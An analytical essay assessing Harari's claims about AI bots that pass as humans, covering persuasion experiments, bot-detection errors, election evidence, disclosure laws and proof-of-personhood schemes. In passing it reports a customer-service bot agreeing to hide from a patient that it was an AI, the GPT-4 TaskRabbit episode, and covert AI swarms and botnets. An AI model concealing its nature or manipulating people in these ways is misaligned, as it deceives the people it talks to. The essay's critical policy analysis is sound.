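Outside an experiment, the hard part is getting people to listen. In 2025 Chen, Kalla and colleagues found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign advertisements and somewhat cheaper per persuaded voter ($48 to $74, against $100), but much harder to use on a large scale. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), a study of 19,145 participants, found that newer models were more persuasive than the advertisements. But people still have to engage with the bot, which the persuasion researcher David Rand calls "a high bar to clear" in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). A false identity might help most here. It doesn't seem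 to make a bot's argument stronger, but it could get the bot into conversations that people would refuse to have with a machine, an effect that none of these experiments measured.

Harari's evidence is weaker than he makes it sound. In *Nexus* he cites a study of AI-written disinformation and says that people tended to believe it, although they saw through falsehoods written by humans. The study is Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani's *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans* (2023), in which 697 people read tweets on topics such as vaccines and climate change. They scored 0.92 out of 1 at recognising false tweets written by humans and 0.89 at recognising those written by GPT-3. The difference is real but small, and people saw through most of the AI's falsehoods too. They could not tell which tweets were the AI's, which supports Harari's first premise. In retelling the TaskRabbit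 story, he leaves out that the experimenters suggested TaskRabbit to GPT-4 and operated the website for it.

### How many bots are there?

*Nexus* gives three figures for the share of Twitter content produced by bots: almost 20% of tweets about the 2016 US election, 43.2% of tweets in a 2020 study, and 20.8% to 29.2% of content in 2022. Harari presents them as a worsening trend, but the studies used different samples and methods, so they can't show one.

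The 2016 figure comes from Bessi and Ferrara's *Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion* (2016). They ran the 50,000 most active accounts through BotOrNot, a program that scores how automated an account looks, and extrapolated to the remaining accounts. The 2022 figure comes from the web analytics company Similarweb, which estimated that bots made up less than 5% of Twitter's daily US users but posted far more than their share. Both figures predate ChatGPT. The bots they counted could flood a hashtag, but few could have sustained an argument, so the figures provide little evidence of how often people mistake a bot for a person in conversation.

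The counts are also unreliable, because a detector that wrongly flags even a small share of humans will count many people as bots. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 accounts are bots, and that a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the humans. It flags 450 bots and 950 people, so a researcher who trusts it will report that 14% of accounts are bots when only 5% are, and about two thirds of the flagged accounts will be human. If there were no bots at all, it would still flag 10% of the accounts. In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (2020), Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested Botometer, BotOrNot's successor, on accounts whose owners they already knew. It misclassified many humans as bots and many bots as humans, and its scores changed over time.

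Language models make detection software more likely to miss bots, because a bot that writes well looks human to software as well as to people. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2024), Yang and Menczer identified 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to run on ChatGPT. They found the accounts because some had accidentally posted the chatbot's standard refusals. Nobody knows how many operators escaped detection by being more careful.

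A more recent study, *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (Sun et al., 2025), looked at text rather than accounts, running about 2.4 million posts through an AI-text detector. Between January 2022 and October 2024, the share it attributed to AI rose from about 2% to 37% on the blogging site Medium and to 39% on the question-and-answer site Quora, but only from 1.3% to 2.5% on Reddit. ChatGPT didn't exist in January 2022, so most of the posts flagged then were probably false positives. Without them, the estimate for Reddit in late 2024 falls to perhaps 1%. None of these figures measures the share of posts made by bots, because many people post chatbot text under their own names.

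The security company Imperva reported in 2025 that automated programs produced 51% of web traffic, but this much-quoted figure doesn't measure bots' share of conversation, because it includes search engines and price scrapers, which visit pages without talking to anyone. Harari said the democratic conversation would collapse once "most voices" in it were AI. Evidence from Reddit, the forum most like that conversation, suggests that AI was nowhere near this point, at least as of two years ago.

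### Has public debate broken down?

In the Economist essay, Harari asked readers to imagine AI tools mass-producing political content and fake news for the 2024 presidential race. Reviews of that year's elections found much less than that. For *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in Wired magazine's database of political AI use. Half of the 78 had no deceptive purpose, and people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Simon and Altay's *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, likewise concluded that the early alarm was overblown. They argued that misinformation was never scarce and is limited by people's attention and their willingness to believe it.

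The election also passed Przeworski's minimal test. Kamala Harris conceded the day after the vote and the losing party left office.

These reviews only partly answer Harari, because they cover deepfakes, which are forged recordings, while he worries about bots that converse with people. Journalists can list the forgeries that people noticed, but those lists won't include a bot that passes as human for months.

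Four days before the November 2026 midterms, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported that a growing number of campaigns were experimenting with chatbots that text voters, record what they care about and sometimes try to change their minds. One user was Ace Parsi, a Democrat in West Virginia who describes himself as "personally pretty against AI". A chatbot that texts for a candidate is very different from a million fake citizens, but Hackenburg and colleagues also cite reports that covert influence operations now use AI to hold two-way conversations.

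A month after the vote, it is too early for studies like those of 2024. Two weeks after it, Tadepalli (2026) argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there was no evidence of AI persuasion working in the real world, although every campaign and intelligence agency could use the technology. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, had also warned that skill in a conversation may not turn into influence. The lack of evidence suggests that bots did not move voters by anything like the 13 points seen in experiments, because somebody would probably have noticed. Shifts of a point or two would be much harder to detect and could still decide a close race.

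The main argument on Harari's side appeared in *Science* in January 2026. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder and colleagues describe groups of AI-run accounts that keep stable identities, remember past exchanges, coordinate with one another and adapt to people's responses, with little human supervision. Schroeder's co-authors include Maria Ressa, as well as Rand and Christopher Summerfield, who worked on some of the persuasion research. They stress the danger of fake consensus. People judge what is normal partly by what those around them seem to think, so a swarm could shift opinion by making a fringe view look popular, even without winning arguments.

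None of the experiments above would detect this, because they all measure one speaker's effect on one listener. This version of Harari's claim is better than the one about wasted debates, and it depends much more on bots passing as people, since a crowd of labelled bots is no evidence of what other people think. But the article is a warning about what AI makes possible, and it doesn't report a swarm that has changed an election.

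Harari's forecast about trust is the hardest to check. Jones thinks people should be "much less confident" that a stranger online is human, but surveys don't show whether they are. The Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) found that 76% of Americans think it is very or extremely important to be able to tell whether AI made a picture, video or text, and that 53% have little or no confidence that they can. Harari describes the same worry, but about telling people from bots.

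Trust between people fell long before chatbots. The share of Americans who say that most people can be trusted dropped from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018, according to another Pew report, *Americans' Trust in One Another* (2025). It was still 34% in 2023 and 2024, when ChatGPT was already in wide use. These figures fit Harari's later view, that distrust came first and makes AI more dangerous, better than his prediction in Geneva that fake people would make trust collapse. But the survey question is about people in general, including neighbours and colleagues, so the answers might not reveal a fall in trust in strangers online.

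## The proposed ban on bots that pose as people

Harari wants to ban bots from posing as people but would keep the technology legal. In a passage of *Nexus* that a reader posted on Goodreads, he says the law should prohibit "any attempt by a nonhuman agent to pass itself off as a human", whether or not it imitates a particular person. AI doctors and teachers would stay legal as long as they identify themselves as AI. In the Geneva version of the proposal, platforms that fail to keep fake people out would also be guilty.

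Many people post chatbot-written text under their own names and may barely have read it. The wording of Harari's rule doesn't settle whether an AI is passing for a human in such cases.

### The comparison with counterfeit money

The comparison between fake people and fake money comes from Daniel Dennett, whose essay on "counterfeit people" appeared in The Atlantic on 16 May 2023. He called them "the most dangerous artifacts in human history", according to extracts in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*. Harari made the same comparison in Montréal eight days later and again in Geneva that July. In *Nexus*, Harari credits Dennett with proposing that governments outlaw fake humans as firmly as they outlawed fake money.

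Dennett proposed a broader ban, which would outlaw both creating and "passing along" counterfeit people, whereas Harari would let anyone build a bot. The DigiDan project illustrates the difference. Anna Strasser and Eric Schwitzgebel trained a chatbot on Dennett's writings, put ten philosophical questions to it and to Dennett, and asked experts on his work to tell the answers apart. The experts did better than chance but sometimes mistook the chatbot's answers for Dennett's. Harari's rule would allow this because the researchers were testing an imitation and not passing it off as Dennett, but a literal ban on creating counterfeit people might make them offenders.

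Dennett probably didn't intend that, because he also proposed a watermark. Most of the world's currencies carry a pattern, the EURion constellation, that photocopiers can recognise. He wanted AI companies to build something similar into their systems' output, so that phones and computers would warn people about it, with "horrific penalties" for anyone who removed the mark. A fake that people are warned about is hardly a counterfeit, so the two proposals are closer in practice than they look.

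The comparison with money works well in one respect. Forged notes harm even people who never touch them, because shopkeepers start to doubt every note, and hidden bots can likewise make people doubt every stranger. The law also punishes people who knowingly spend forged notes, which gives Harari a precedent for punishing those who spread fake people they didn't make.

The analogy between counterfeit money and bots that pose as people fails on verification. A central bank designs the notes, records their serial numbers and can examine a doubtful one. People have no issuer, so to give them the same protection, some authority would have to certify everyone who wants to speak online, which is much more intrusive than anything a banknote requires. Mistakes would also do more harm, because a platform that rejects a genuine human silences that person, while a shop that refuses a genuine note only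 loses a sale.

Governments' record on counterfeiting is also worse than Harari suggests. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?*, by the philosopher John Danaher, takes up a distinction Tim Worstall made in a comment on Schliesser's article, between false coins that contained too little precious metal, which undermined trust in money, and those that were false only because someone other than the ruler had made them. Rulers often punished forgers to protect their own power, and debased the coinage themselves when they needed to pay for a war. A government that certified humans could likewise be tempted to crack down on other people's bots while running its own.

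Danaher suspects that educated people fear counterfeit people partly because AI threatens their own privileges, and he cites studies of three kinds of work in which less skilled workers gained most from AI. He admits that he is speculating about motives, that the companies that own the AI may gain far more, and that his argument doesn't answer Dennett's fears of manipulation. His argument is also a weak objection to Harari's ban, since AI can help a junior employee write better reports without posing as a person.

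Danaher also doubts that AI threatens freedom mainly through its resemblance to people. This is more awkward for Harari because the recommendation algorithms he blames for so much of the damage up to 2024 never posed as people, so his ban would not affect them.

### What the law already covers

In the New York Times essay that Tony reprinted, Harari wrote that creating fake humans had been impossible before the rise of AI, "so nobody bothered to outlaw doing so". But in 2018 California had passed a law against bots that deceive people. According to Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019), it took effect on 1 July 2019. The law restricts the use of bots, not their creation, but so does Harari's own proposal.

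The law is narrow. *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, as published by Public.Law, makes it unlawful to use a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, but only if the user also intends to deceive the person about the message's content to promote a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who discloses the bot is not liable under the section. Using a bot for a year to turn Californians against their neighbours would probably fall outside the law if the bot never mentioned a product or an election.

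California's Assembly Bill 410, considered in 2025, was much closer to Harari's rule. It would have covered any bot that a reasonable person could take for human, whatever its purpose. Operators would have had to ensure that the bot disclosed what it was at first contact, answered truthfully when asked and did not mislead anyone about its identity. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *AB 410* (2025), quotes *Nexus* in support. It also describes a customer service bot from Bland AI that readily agreed to hide from a patient that she was talking to an AI. A committee held the bill back on 29 August 2025 (California Legislature, *Assembly Bill No. 410*, 2025).

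The European Union now has a general disclosure rule in Article 50 of its AI Act. Companies that supply an AI system meant to interact with people must design it so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility.

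Article 50 of the EU AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026). An amending regulation had come into force six days earlier. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that it postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 but left the substance of the transparency duties unchanged. Suppliers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to mark AI-generated content, according to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus* (2026), but the duty to disclose a chatbot had no such grace period. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the compliance site ComplianceHub.Wiki.

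By June 2026, eleven American states had also passed laws on chatbots that deal with consumers, according to Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* (2026). The details of the Maine and New York laws below come from *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*, a survey by the law firm Wiley.

| Law | Applies from | Who must comply | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2018 bot law | July 2019 | People who use bots to sell things or influence votes | Not to deceive people with a hidden bot |
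| Maine, consumer law | September 2025 | Businesses that use chatbots with consumers | To disclose the AI if a reasonable consumer could take it for a person |
| New York, companion law | November 2025 | Operators of AI companions | To disclose the AI, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | August 2026 | Suppliers and users of AI systems | To disclose the AI unless it is obvious |
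| Washington, companion law | January 2027 | Operators of AI companions | To disclose the AI, and to stop it from claiming to be human |

Washington's law goes beyond disclosure and bans impersonation, but only for chatbots that sustain a relationship with a user. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), the operator of a companion chatbot must tell users, at the start and at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human. The operator must also take "reasonable measures" to prevent the chatbot from claiming to be human, even when a user asks.

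A few states ban presenting an AI as a qualified health professional. California forbids chatbots to imply that they hold a health care licence, and Nevada has a similar rule for mental health care. Tennessee forbids companies to advertise an AI as able to act as a qualified mental health professional. These bans are stricter than Harari's rule because they apply even if everybody knows that the therapist is an AI. In his New York Times essay, Harari looked forward to AI psychotherapists.

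Most of these laws regulate chatbots that companies offer openly, often to people who already know they are talking to a bot. Harari worries about anonymous accounts in political arguments. Article 50 and California's 2018 law can apply to some of those accounts, but neither requires social media platforms to look for them. In *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus still calls for an American federal law like the one Dennett proposed.

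### Free speech and anonymity

In *Nexus*, Harari calls banning bots "a simple issue" because bots have no rights. But the people who run the bots do have rights, and they would go to jail under the ban.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected to California's bill in 2018, when it still covered every social bot. EFF argued that a bot's output is often a person's own speech "processed through a computer program". Poets and satirists also use bots, and some of their work would fail if they had to disclose the bot. In *Regulating Bot Speech*, the legal scholars Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo concluded that fear of political manipulation doesn't justify making artists reveal whether a person is behind their work.

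American law doesn't clearly favour either side. The committee analysis of Assembly Bill 410 quotes Cass Sunstein, who finds it hard to see why an AI would have free speech rights when a toaster has none, but adds that restrictions on AI speech might violate the rights of humans. In a 2024 Supreme Court case, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that constitutional protection may weaken as a machine's output becomes less closely tied to a human's choices. By that reasoning, however, the propaganda bots Harari fears most may have the best claim to protection, because their owners choose the messages with care.

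His reply works better if the law only forbids bots from posing as people. A propagandist who has to label a bot can still publish every argument, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that courts routinely uphold disclosure requirements. EFF itself accepted that the government might be able to require labels on bots that try to sway votes, especially at a large scale, because such bots can "manufacture consensus". Schroeder and colleagues fear the same of AI swarms. The objection is therefore strong against a rule that covers every bot, but much weaker against one limited to political bots.

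California's legislators largely took that advice, limiting the bill to sales and elections and dropping a requirement that platforms judge reported accounts within 72 hours. EFF welcomed the result. But narrow rules are also hard to apply. Calo told a reporter that it isn't always clear when a bot is trying to influence an election, particularly if its text is unpredictable, and wondered whether the uncertainty would discourage lawful bots (quoted in Stanford CIS's *A California law now means chatbots have to disclose they're not human*).

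EFF also worried about anonymity, because someone whom a platform wrongly labels a bot may have to reveal who they are to get the label removed. Harari's answer about the rights of bots doesn't address this, because the person who loses anonymity is human.

### Catching the bots

In a letter to California's legislators in April 2018, EFF asked how a platform could be expected to spot a bot designed well enough to fool a reasonable person. Platforms do have information that readers lack, such as internet addresses, mouse movements and the timing of keystrokes. But a determined operator can fake these signals, and people who dictate posts because of a disability or hide their location for safety may look automated. Many accounts are "centaurs", run by a human and a machine together.

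Heavy penalties could lead platforms to remove more real people by mistake. A manager who faces 20 years in jail for letting a bot in, but no penalty for removing a human, will remove anyone suspected of being a bot. Even if a detector wrongly flagged only one human in a thousand, a platform with 100 million human users would expel 100,000 people.

Harari is more optimistic because of the success of email spam filters. In *Nexus* he recalls that spam clogged inboxes until the filters improved, and that by 2015 Google could claim that Gmail blocked 99.9% of it. According to the New York Times review that Picciano reprinted in *New Book*, Harari concludes that big technology companies usually build better algorithms once they really want to.

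Spam is easier to filter than bots that pose as people. Spammers send similar messages to huge numbers of people and usually want them to click on something. Recipients recognise spam and report it, which gives the filter examples to learn from, but people can't reliably report bots they don't recognise. Mistakes also matter less, since the recipient can still find a legitimate email in the spam folder. A spam filter doesn't need to determine whether a human wrote the message. Platforms could likewise look for accounts that act together, which would catch some swarms without asking anyone to prove that they are human.

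If detection fails, the alternative is proof of personhood, a way for account holders to show that they are real people. In a Montréal discussion that Mila reported, Harari suggested that people should sign up for social media in a physical building by signing a piece of paper. Mollman noted that Worldcoin, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, uses an iris scanner instead.

Neither method shows who writes the posts afterwards, because a person can sign up and hand the account to a bot. Their main benefit is that they limit the number of bots. If an operator had to pay each recruit $20 to sign up and hand over the account, ten thousand bots would cost $200,000. A million would cost $20 million, and a million people would know about the scheme. This could keep the bots' share of a debate low, which matters more than keeping every bot out.

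Enforcing the ban puts privacy at risk. Harari's paper register could let a government identify the person behind every account, and a person whose iris scan is stolen can't replace their iris as easily as a password. A better design would have an issuer check each person once and give them a digital credential that proves to a website that the holder is human without revealing who they are. The issuer could still refuse people, and anyone without documents or unable to reach an office might be excluded from the conversation that the ban is supposed to protect.

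### Would a label help?

Telling people that an AI wrote a message does little to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinion by 9.7 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although about 95% of the people who saw a label believed it.

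This fits what Chen, Kalla and colleagues found in live conversations, and Tomaino's experiments suggest that a label could even make a bot more persuasive. A disclosure rule probably would not make propaganda less convincing, so that is not a good reason to support one.

A better reason to label bots is that people can then decide, before they begin, whether to spend an evening arguing with a machine or tell it about their lives. Labels also let people discount apparent public support. If 900 of the 1,000 comments in favour of a policy carry a bot label, readers know they can learn little from the comments about what other citizens think, however good the arguments are.

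Only honest operators will label their bots. Once labels are common, readers may assume that unlabeled accounts are human, which would make hidden bots more credible than they are now. Many of the people running those bots will be anonymous or abroad, and courts cannot easily reach them. The platform is often the only party a court can reach, so Harari has good reason to hold platforms responsible, even though that is also the part of his proposal most likely to hurt real people.
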